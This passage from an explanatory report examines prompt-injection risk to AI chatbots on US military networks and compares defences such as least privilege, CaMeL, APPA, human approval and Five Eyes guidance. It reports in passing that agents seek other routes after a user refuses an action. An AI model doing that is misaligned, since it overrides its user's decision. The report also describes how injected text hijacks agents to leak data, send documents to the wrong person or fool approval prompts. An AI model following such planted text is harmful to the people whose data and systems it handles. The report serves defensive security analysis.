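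The authorisation covers loss of availability less thoroughly than the other two risks. DISA bases its controls for Levels 5 and 6 on high confidentiality and high integrity (keeping data correct), but it evaluates availability only against the government's basic cloud standard. Anyone who needs more has to put it in the contract. This seems reasonable for a chatbot that drafts memos, since staff can write memos themselves. The weaker coverage would matter much more to a headquarters that had cut its planning staff because nine people with a chatbot could do the work.

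Isolation therefore protects well against theft by outsiders, partially against insiders, and poorly against false or missing answers. It gives less protection to organisations that rely more heavily on a chatbot's summaries to make decisions.

### The case for speed and secure hosting

The officials behind GenAI.mil see delay as a danger in itself. One told Vincent that the Department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy new capabilities faster than its adversaries could adapt. Michael said of the uncertainty that had kept people from using AI earlier, "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that".

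The security case for chatbots on military networks is based on where they are hosted. A defence official told Nextgov that controlled information can't go into a commercial model, so engineers built a separate environment for it. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported similar remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said the Department had recreated the AI tools internally instead of just connecting to them remotely.

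The best argument for this approach is that staff might otherwise use public chatbots. Some told DefenseScoop that they had done so for military paperwork, and one official was concerned that this could have exposed data. An approved platform is safer for the same work, and a slow launch would have prolonged the use of public chatbots. For ordinary memos, the platform probably reduces the overall risk even if its models can still follow injected instructions.

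Training lagged behind the fast launch, however. A week later, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, although CDAO's announcement had promised free training. Live and on-demand courses are now available for each product, according to Lopez. Courses can teach people not to enter personal data, but people can't avoid text that is hidden from them.

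### "A spy in your ranks"

Before GenAI.mil existed, Marine Corps Times reported warnings from current and former military officers about prompt injection. Liav Caspi, a veteran of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, said an enemy could make a chatbot delete records or bias decisions, which he compared to "having a spy in your ranks." Caspi co-founded Legit Security, which had recently found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, so he has commercial reasons to draw attention to the threat.

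His comparison is right about access, because a hijacked chatbot already has an account and a reason to be on the network. But unlike a human spy, who keeps working for the enemy and can adapt, an injected chatbot follows the planted text only while that text is in its context, unless the attacker has also altered its memory or a stored document. Hardy's confused deputy is a closer comparison, since the chatbot has no loyalty to the attacker.

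Microsoft replied that its security team constantly attacks Copilot to find such flaws, blocks users who try to exploit them and watches for abnormal behaviour. It said its AI systems remain resilient for all customers, including defence customers. However, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". The later attacks on Copilot support Stuckey's view, though newer models resist far more injections than 2025 models did.

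Some of the report's other evidence concerns a different threat, the use of AI by attackers. Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard, described an exercise in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" a team of human defenders. They could watch it scan their networks and create fake usernames, but couldn't keep up. The report doesn't describe the AI hijacking a military chatbot.

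### Ask Sage and restricted data

Caspi thinks nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so he advises organisations to limit what an AI assistant and its user can reach. The US Army had bought a product based on this idea, Ask Sage, through contracts worth at least $11 million. Ask Sage connects users to several commercial models and lets them restrict which Army data each model can use. It also keeps Army data apart from users' prompts and outside sources, according to Marine Corps Times.

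Caspi, who doesn't work for the Army, compared an injection there to an insider who is locked in one room and can't carry anything out. Slonopas, who uses Ask Sage, said he was confident in the Army's defensive tools. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, said the company had stopped every attack on it. He was referring to attacks on the company in general, and Marine Corps Times gives no test results showing how often an injection succeeds against Ask Sage.

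Restricting the data a model can access limits what an injection can expose. If a supply officer gives the model only this month's fuel records, an injection can't make it reveal personnel files, but it can still make the model report the wrong amount of fuel.

Restrictions also depend on the people who set them. A hurried user may select a whole archive because it is easier than choosing the right folder. A defence official told DefenseScoop that Ask Sage and the Army's CamoGPT offered more security and more applications than GenAI.mil at its launch. But Air & Space Forces Magazine has since described GenAI.mil as the military's only approved AI platform. Larger platforms make it harder to decide on access case by case.

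### Small facts that add up

Other critics worry more about many harmless facts collected in one place than about any single secret. Travel forms, fuel orders and cancelled leave may each be unclassified, but together they could reveal that a unit is about to deploy. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* argues that GenAI.mil increases this risk because it encourages people to store projects and return to the same system every day. The article cites research in which people disclosed more to conversational programs than to other people or in questionnaires. It also mentions players of the game War Thunder who posted restricted military documents to win arguments about weapons.

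Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI systems for military use, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much information to get a better answer. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody can simply wipe information from a system once it is there. Both were talking about ordinary users, with no attacker involved.

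The stored material would make a later attack more valuable. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* (2025) quotes Joshua Copeland, a cybersecurity expert at Tulane University, as saying that anyone who compromises a workstation or a common access card, the military's identity card, now also gets "a powerful AI console". An attacker with this access doesn't need an injection. If the chatbot uses the cardholder's permissions, it gives the attacker no new authority, but it can find and summarise in minutes what might otherwise take days to read. The old conversations are also a source of data that did not exist before the platform.

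The critics have not shown that any of this has happened on GenAI.mil. Their argument is strongest where users keep long histories and connect large document stores, and much weaker for someone who asks for help wording an email. Shorter storage times and separate projects would reduce the danger without closing the platform.

### The public record of military incidents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a successful injection attack on a military chatbot. Foreign Policy In Focus, which would have had good reason to cite one, acknowledged after the August launches that the rollout had not yet led to a catastrophic breach. The warnings are based on demonstrations against commercial products such as Copilot and Gemini, and on the general vulnerability of language models to injection.

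The lack of public reports is only weak evidence of safety. Few victims of the Drift breach came forward, even though they were companies with customers to inform. A military that announced a successful injection would confirm to the attacker that it had worked, and a foreign intelligence service has no reason to publish its successes. If an injection only removed the mention of a bridge from a summary, the analyst might never find out.

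Outsiders also can't estimate the risk, because they don't know what the NSA's testers tried, which systems the hundreds of thousands of agents can reach, or whether anyone could use the logs to trace a bad answer to the document that caused it. The Department has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of an agent's tools would help an attacker. An overall attack success rate would reveal much less, and OpenAI already publishes such rates for the commercial models.

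## Limiting what a hijacked chatbot can do

Even the most resistant models of late 2026 follow some injected instructions, so developers also need safeguards that work after an injection succeeds. David C advises them to focus on *deterministic safeguards*, meaning limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. An office assistant that summarises mail has to read the mailbox, but it doesn't have to send or delete anything. A developer can give it access to one folder instead of the whole drive, let it write drafts that the user sends, or issue it a key that expires after an hour. Each step shrinks *C*, the set of things the chatbot may do, and so reduces the most an attacker can gain.

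Least privilege prevents any attack that needs authority the chatbot lacks, even if the attacker fully controls the model. It does not stop an attacker from misusing the authority the chatbot has, and a general assistant needs a lot of authority because its user may ask for almost anything.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

An assistant with wide authority can give some of it up when it reads a stranger's text. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the context holds text from several parties, the rule becomes

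permitted actions = *U* ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

where *U* is the user's authority and each *S* is the authority of someone whose text the model has read. The symbol ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common, so reading another source can remove permissions but never add any.

If the attacker wrote the first source, the assistant may still do only what is in *S*₁, which is what the attacker may already do. *C* \ *A* is empty, so the attacker gains no unauthorised access even if the model follows every instruction in the text.

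Now suppose a manager's assistant reads an email from a stranger, and she then asks it to send a contract to her lawyer:

| Text in the assistant's context | May it send the contract? |
|---|---|
| Only the manager's request | Yes |
| Her request and an email from a partner who may also send the contract | Yes |
| Her request and the stranger's email | No |
| Her request and both emails | No |

The third answer is inconvenient because the manager did make the request. But the software receives only a tool call and can't determine whether her request or the stranger's email led the model to write it. The stranger may write to the manager but may not send email in her name, so the assistant can't even reply to the stranger.

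She can start a fresh context without the email and ask again. But if the assistant has saved a note about the email to memory, the note must carry the stranger's restrictions. Otherwise the injection could return later with her full authority. The software also has to track who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult when a record, such as an order, has several authors.

A fresh context doesn't help if she wants the assistant to send a supplier the document he asks for in his email, because the assistant has to read the email to do it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe how such rules strand an agent: once it has read untrusted text, it can't finish the job. Their system labels data with the set of people who may read it, *R*, and a level of trust, *t*. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the label becomes

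(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

so only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and the result has the lower of the two trust levels.

To avoid leaving the agent unable to continue, APPA can open a temporary branch that reads the email and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as one of five file names. The email's text never enters the main context, so the main context keeps its authority. A hostile email can still make the branch return the wrong name from the list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another remedy, FIDES, which stores a tool's result where the planning model can't see it if reading it would reduce the agent's permissions.

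The check happens before a tool runs, so it can miss data that the tool itself reads. One tool in APPA's tests, for example, reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. If the software considers only what the agent has already read, it finds nothing confidential and allows the call. APPA therefore also counts the data that the tool is about to read. Agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs.

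### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in 2025. The system tracks permissions for each piece of data, much as Hardy's capabilities tied a permission to a file. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it divides the work between two models and ordinary software.

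The *privileged* model receives the user's request but none of the outside text. If the manager asks the assistant to send the supplier the document he wants, this model writes a short program before anyone opens the email. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
email = last_email_from("supplier")
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does he want?", email)
file = find_file(title)
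send_email(to=contacts["supplier"], attachment=file)
```

The *quarantined* model reads the email but has no tools. It returns a title, which ordinary software stores as `title` without showing it to the privileged model. If the supplier has hidden an instruction to delete the manager's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files.

The supplier could still make the quarantined model return "staff salaries" instead of "price list". CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before sending the email, the software checks whether the supplier may read the attached file. He may read the price list but not the salaries, so the software blocks an email with the salaries attached.

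Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023, but without this last check. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an injection in his design could change the address that the quarantined model extracts, sending a document to the wrong person without altering the plan.

CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan and blocks data flows that its policies forbid, but it only limits other attacks. For example, the supplier might get a different document that he is allowed to read, or influence the wording of a reply. Someone also has to write the policies and update them. That worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system of cloud permissions.

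The 2025 tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, together with injections that try to misuse the agent's tools. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, according to Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The result depended heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's figures for two of them:

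| Setting | Tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed with o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Office | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 963 | 1 of 963 |

Agents without CaMeL also fail some tasks, so CaMeL does not cause every failure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's tasks without CaMeL. This test was set up differently from the one with CaMeL, so comparing them shows only roughly how much CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed, but the reduction was clearly large for that model.

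### CaMeL since 2025

Later researchers found gaps in CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each running CaMeL. A main agent got data on job applicants from one agent, summarised it and asked another to send the summary to a colleague. The main agent included the summary in the text of its request, and the receiving agent treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the applicants' database therefore reached a privileged model, which added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

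Passing instructions and data between agents separately fixed this. In tests with five models, injections succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it on its own. None succeeded after the fix.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies other gaps in CaMeL, which, like any deterministic safeguard, protects a system only as well as its programmers wrote it. For example, if a program sets a value to "urgent" only when an email mentions a deadline, the email has influenced that value, but CaMeL may still label it as trusted.

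CaMeL has particular difficulty with agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at each new screen before choosing the next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan for every likely screen in advance. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches. An attacker couldn't add a step, but could get the agent to take the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advert as a cookie notice.

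Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, check the plan before it runs. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network:

Always(disconnected(*computer*) ⇒ approved(*computer*))

CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before the agent runs it and reports which path breaks the rule, so the model can fix the plan.

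Commercial products have adopted little of this work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they relied mainly on the user's approval or on another model that reviews actions. Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a model that reviews the agent's actions. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the proposed action and can veto it, and Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. Keeping web pages away from the critic makes it harder to attack, but it is still a model and can make mistakes. The site restriction is closer to a deterministic safeguard, provided the attacker can't influence which sites count as relevant.

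Such a restriction is valuable because browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, but an agent may read both, which can undo that protection. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated data theft across sites with OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. It also found that a successful injection would meet the conditions for such a theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet.

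### Simpler designs and the tasks they rule out

A developer can get some of CaMeL's protection from a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* sets out six such designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never reads the results. A shop's chatbot could show a customer a link to her last order or send her to the password-change page. Text planted in the order record can't hijack the model, because the model never receives it. But the chatbot couldn't work out when her parcel will arrive, because it would have to read the order record to determine that it needs the carrier's tracking page.

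In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to her boss, text planted in the calendar can change what the email contains, but it can't add a recipient. How much the pattern limits an attack depends on the plan. If the plan specifies only finding and moving files, injected text might still get the agent to move private ones to a public drive. The pattern also can't handle tasks such as "deal with the requests in my inbox", because the agent can't list the necessary actions before reading the requests.

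The *map-reduce* pattern suits large numbers of documents. A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers. A recruiter could use it to check whether each CV meets a requirement, with only yes or no allowed as an answer. An applicant who hides an instruction in their CV can change the answer for that CV but not for anyone else's. However, the recruiter can't ask which two applicants would work best together, because the final step never receives the CVs.

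### Asking a person to approve

Requiring the user's approval can stop an action that every rule allows but the user doesn't want. If a hijacked assistant tries to email a document to a stranger, she can refuse. *Design Patterns* considers approval a small burden in a desktop email program but a much bigger one with a voice assistant. It also warns that even an attentive user may miss private data hidden in a reply she asked for.

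Most requests for approval are harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If an employee receives 50 a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, she will see a hostile request about once every 20 working days. If she approves every request without reading it, she will still be right 999 times out of 1,000.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may keep approving out of habit or because they are under pressure to finish, so past approvals may mislead a tool that learns from them. Refusals can also fail, because agents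 look for another way to do what the user has refused.

An approval request can also be misleading. If the hijacked model writes the summary, it might offer to "send the supplier the price list" while the attachment contains everyone's salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. Ordinary software should therefore read the recipient and attachment from the tool call and show them to the user. APPA also ties each approval to one exact call, so an agent can't reuse the approval.

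Developers can also have the chatbot ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that running commands in a sandbox cut its coding agent's requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), but this is only safe if the sandbox is set up correctly. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), software tracked where data came from and asked a person only when an action failed a policy check. This reduced requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of completed tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when they can't.

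Human approval works best when it is used rarely, for serious actions. When people have to approve everything, it gives them little protection and may give them false confidence.

### Logs, revocation and recovery

Logging reveals an attack but can help limit it only if a person or software checks the logs while the attack is under way. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft from its logs, but only after the data had been taken. For a chatbot, investigators also have to trace each tool call to the text that prompted it, and the records that CaMeL keeps for each value would make this easier.

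Revoking access limits the damage by stopping further actions. Staff can do it quickly if each chatbot has its own service identity, because they can disable one chatbot without shutting down the others. Keys that expire after an hour end some attacks that nobody has noticed. If software limits how fast the chatbot can act, the company can also calculate the most it could lose:

greatest loss = limit per hour × hours until revocation

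With the broadband company's limit of 20 records an hour, a dishonest customer can get at most 160 records if staff disable the helpdesk chatbot after eight hours. Revoking access is often slow. Access was revoked about eight hours after the tampered release at Cline, and 12 days after the first Salesforce thefts in the Drift breach.

After staff disable an account, the injected text may still be in a mailbox, a document store or the chatbot's memory, and the attack can start again as soon as they restore access. They have to find and remove the text first, and replace any passwords or keys the chatbot could read.

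Recovery limits how long damage lasts only when the damage can be reversed. A company can restore deleted records, for example, but can't get stolen ones back. Developers can make more actions reversible by keeping earlier versions of each record, or by holding payments for an hour before they leave the bank. Kravchenko and colleagues mention research systems that save the state of a running program so that it can be restored later, but restoring the program doesn't recall emails it has already sent.

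### Do the limits defeat the purpose?

People want an assistant that can read whatever arrives and act on it, and these safeguards prevent some of that. If the safeguards make the chatbot no longer worth using, users will turn them off, as many did with approvals.

Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with its own, less restrictive design, and *Flowsh* (2026) measures the overhead of tracking data through an agent's shell commands.

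| Test in 2026 | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| CaMeL on maintenance tasks | Completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, tested for *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 harmless tasks completed, against 59 with the looser design |
| CaMeL for agents that operate a screen | At least 43% of the performance of leading models lost |
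| *Flowsh* | 25–34% more time and 24–55% more tokens |

The first figure reflects only the effect of planning in advance, because Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies on where data could flow. Such policies might have stopped more tasks. Most failures occurred when a task turned out, halfway through, to need a step missing from the agent's plan. The *SecureClaw* result is a less reliable measure of CaMeL, because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and were comparing it with their own system.

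CaMeL's drawbacks seem to shrink as models improve, because better models write better plans, but its measurable benefit shrinks too. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, attacks on the older GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 doesn't need CaMeL, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks. In Anthropic's tests, a better attacker succeeded far more often against models that had resisted a weaker one. CaMeL's restrictions on the plan don't depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

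Some limits barely reduce a chatbot's usefulness. If the broadband company makes its database enforce each customer's own permissions, the helpdesk chatbot loses only the ability to show customers other people's records, which it should never do. According to *Design Patterns*, planning in advance should likewise take little away from an email assistant in most cases, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what the assistant does.

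The objection is much stronger for an agent that must act on what strangers write, such as one that handles a company's incoming requests. If a stranger's email can trigger any action, no design can guarantee that the action won't be harmful. The company can still divide the job according to how much harm each task could do. It might let the agent sort requests and draft replies freely, but pay suppliers only through a separate program that takes bank details from the company's own records, never from an email.

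## Who may accept the remaining risk in mission-critical use

A use is *mission-critical* if its failure would stop an organisation from doing its main job or put lives in danger. For example, a hospital chatbot that can change prescriptions is mission-critical, while one that drafts the newsletter is not. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Someone has to accept it, reduce it further or decide against the use.

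### The argument for refusing some uses

The argument has three premises:

1. Some injections will succeed.
2. The chatbot's authority limits the damage a successful one can do.
3. Critical work often needs wide authority.

A language model is therefore unsuitable where damage on that scale would be intolerable. Britain's NCSC similarly advises developers to keep models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

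Suppose an army has 50 fuel depots, each with a clerk who reads written orders and releases the fuel. The army is considering an agent that would do this at every depot.

### People are deceived too

Supporters of the agent may fairly reply that forged orders also fool clerks, so the agent only has to do better than the clerks. Attackers are also getting better at deceiving people. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, finds that AI makes it possible to create high-quality phishing messages and deepfakes.

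Suppose a forged order fools a clerk 2% of the time and the agent 0.5% of the time, and an attacker sends the same order to all 50 depots:

| | 50 clerks deciding separately | The same agent at 50 depots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of depots emptied | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of losing all 50 | Practically zero | Up to 0.5% |

The agent does four times better on average. But copies of one model may all succeed or fail together, as with the email sent to a thousand inboxes. The army would then have a 1 in 200 chance of losing all 50 depots at once. It can probably fight with one depot empty, but not with all of them empty.

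Clerks don't fail entirely independently either, because a good forgery may fool many of them. But one suspicious clerk can call headquarters, which can warn the others. An army could get some of the same benefit from agents by running different models at different depots.

The comparison with people shows that a small failure rate isn't enough to rule out a chatbot, but it gives little information about the worst case, which matters most in mission-critical work.

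### Advice can do as much damage as action

The chatbot's authority limits the damage it can do itself, but people also act on its advice. If the agent only recommends releases and a tired officer signs every one, an attacker can in effect use the officer's authority.

The army has to include in the remaining risk everything people would do on the agent's recommendation without checking it. Removing the agent's tools reduces the danger only if someone checks its recommendations against another source, such as the headquarters' own list of orders.

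### Dividing the authority

The claim that critical work needs wide authority is the weakest part of the argument, because an organisation can often divide the authority between the chatbot, ordinary software and people. The army could have software at each depot limit automatic releases to 10% of the stock per day, and require an officer to approve anything larger. If the agents failed at all 50 depots on the same day, the army would lose

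50 × 10% = 5 depots' worth of fuel

instead of 50. The agents could still handle most ordinary orders. The loss would grow if nobody noticed for several days, so the army would also need daily stock checks.

This approach fails when a single step must both read text from outsiders and take a dangerous action, and nobody has time to check it. For example, an air-defence unit might want a language model to read intercepted radio messages and order a launch within seconds. Even with a limit on the number of launches, the first one could hit an airliner.

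### The cost of waiting

Refusing to allow a chatbot can also cause harm. For example, vehicles may run out of fuel if clerks working without one process orders too slowly. The Department of War (2026) titled the main part of its January strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and US law requires the Department to weigh the disadvantages of slowing AI down when it sets security rules for contractors.

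If an attacker tries once a year, the agent without a release limit loses an average of a quarter of a depot per year. Slow clerks could easily cost the army more than that. But over 20 years, the chance that all 50 agents fail together at least once is as high as

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%

An army that could not recover from losing all its fuel shouldn't treat that risk as an ordinary yearly loss. If it limits releases so that it can lose at most five depots' worth in a day, comparing average losses becomes much more reasonable. The harm from delay is a good reason to accept a possible loss only if the organisation could survive that loss.

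The argument for refusal therefore applies to fewer uses than it first seems to. An organisation should refuse a use if outsiders' text can reach the model, the model's actions or unchecked advice could cause damage the organisation can't recover from, and no separate limit would stop the damage in time. Hospitals, power companies and armies can still use language models for many other tasks.

### Guidance from six Five Eyes agencies

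On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it and the NSA had produced with four security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), notes that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, but advises organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

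On the same day, the US Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, announced agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. The guidance is about agents and the agreements cover AI more broadly, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But classified data is sensitive, so giving an agent access to it goes beyond the agencies' advice.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case:

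| Category | The agencies' example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can use that access to change contracts and approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks from when it started. An attacker uses an outdated approval to reach account functions, then moves on to refunds. |
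| Behaviour | An agent installs security updates. An insider without the right privileges asks it to delete the firewall's logs as well, and it does. |
| Structural | Several agents pass tasks and errors to each other until the system runs short of resources. One then picks a malicious tool, which spreads false information to the rest. |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can determine which of them, or which design decision, caused it. |

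The agencies discuss prompt injection under behaviour and the confused deputy under privilege. An attack often needs both, so a team that assigns each category to a different person could miss the connection between them.

Besides limiting an agent's permissions, the agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and keys. Its credentials should expire when the job is complete, and it should get credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. Software should check permissions at every request, because if it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using a permission that staff have since withdrawn. The agencies also say that an agent must not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs of its own actions.

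They recommend that people, not the agent, decide which actions require human approval, because an injection could otherwise cause the agent to let a dangerous action through without it. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would do serious harm, for example before deleting critical records.

Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the fuel depots, this advice would favour an agent that schedules deliveries over one that releases fuel, since staff can correct a schedule before the lorries leave, provided they notice the error.

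The guidance lists dozens of measures but gives little indication of which matter most. It mixes limits that ordinary software enforces with checks by another agent, which an injection might also fool. The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, even though they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk work. The most sensible reading is that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and give agents more freedom only as evidence of their security accumulates. The agencies admit that this evidence is hard to get, because the shortcomings of current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

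The agencies tell organisations to name an owner for the risk and define legal accountability in their policies, but they do not specify who that owner should be.

### Three sections of the US defence act for 2026

The US Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for the 2026 fiscal year became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Defense Department to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats including "adversarial prompt injection" and cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training.

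Section 1512 separately requires a review of how well the Department's current practices work. The resulting report to Congress must identify security gaps and assess the risks of the AI software that staff use, with or without authorisation. It would therefore have to cover the public chatbots that some staff used for military paperwork.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Department. The framework must include procedures for reporting incidents, and the Department must use purchasing rules to make contractors follow it. Much of the section concerns tampering and theft, such as the theft of a trained model. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but the framework must cover the unintended exposure of data.

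The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models' performance, testing, documentation and security. The Department must then assess all its "major" AI systems.

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team (1533) | 1 June 2026 |
| Adopt the AI security policy (1512) | 16 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on the contractor framework (1513) | 16 June 2026 |
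| Report on current AI security (1512) | 31 August 2026 |
| Name the organisations that will lead on each area of AI use (1533) | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the assessment framework (1533) | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems (1533) | 1 January 2028 |

The Department doesn't appear to have published the security policy or the August report by early December 2026, and there appears to be no public confirmation that it delivered either. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary published three weeks before the August deadline, described the report as still owed. *Binders won't stop bullets*, another Washington Examiner commentary, noted that the June deadline for the update on contractors had passed but didn't establish whether the Department had met it.

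The lack of a public copy doesn't prove that the Department was late. The law requires it to send the report to two congressional committees, not to publish it, and publishing a list of security gaps would help an attacker. But Congress could confirm that it had received the report without revealing its contents.

The Department has made some related changes, but they do not amount to the policy that Section 1512 requires. Its chief information officer signed guidance on software development with AI on 31 August, the day the report was due (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A senior official also described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

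Congress wanted the Department to build the contractor framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, through which contractors show that they meet security standards. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that certification, due to begin on 10 November, to review how much work it creates for companies. The Department can still write AI rules, but the suspension makes the system for enforcing them less certain.

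The definition of a "major" system also has a gap, because it requires at least 500 users a year as well as a serious effect if compromised. GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold. An agent that helps 40 planners at one headquarters choose targets would not, although its failure could kill far more people than an error in a memo. Even for systems that qualify, the Department may not finish its assessments until more than two years after GenAI.mil's launch.

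### The proposed incident-reporting programme

Congress may also require the Defense Department to collect reports of AI failures. A subcommittee's May 2026 text, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

The proposed definition of an incident covers cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or makes a mission much less reliable. It also covers near misses, in which the system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused serious harm. Staff would have to report exploitable weaknesses too, even if no attacker had used them. A flaw like EchoLeak would therefore count, although nobody is known to have abused it.

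One official would receive the reports and decide whether each needed a response locally, within one programme or across the Department. For the most serious, the Department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and verify the fixes before continuing operational use. Staff and contractors who reported in good faith would have protection from retaliation, because an analyst may otherwise hesitate to admit that a chatbot has misled them.

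The programme would also have to give investigators timely access to logs and model information. From 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive an annual report with the number of incidents and the main trends. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. It could provide the first official count of failures in military AI, although it wouldn't include injections that nobody noticed.

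As of 8 December 2026, the programme was not law. The House had passed its version of the wider bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text and the House released a version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a separate pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems, which would not replace incident reporting.

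### European duties and the military exclusion

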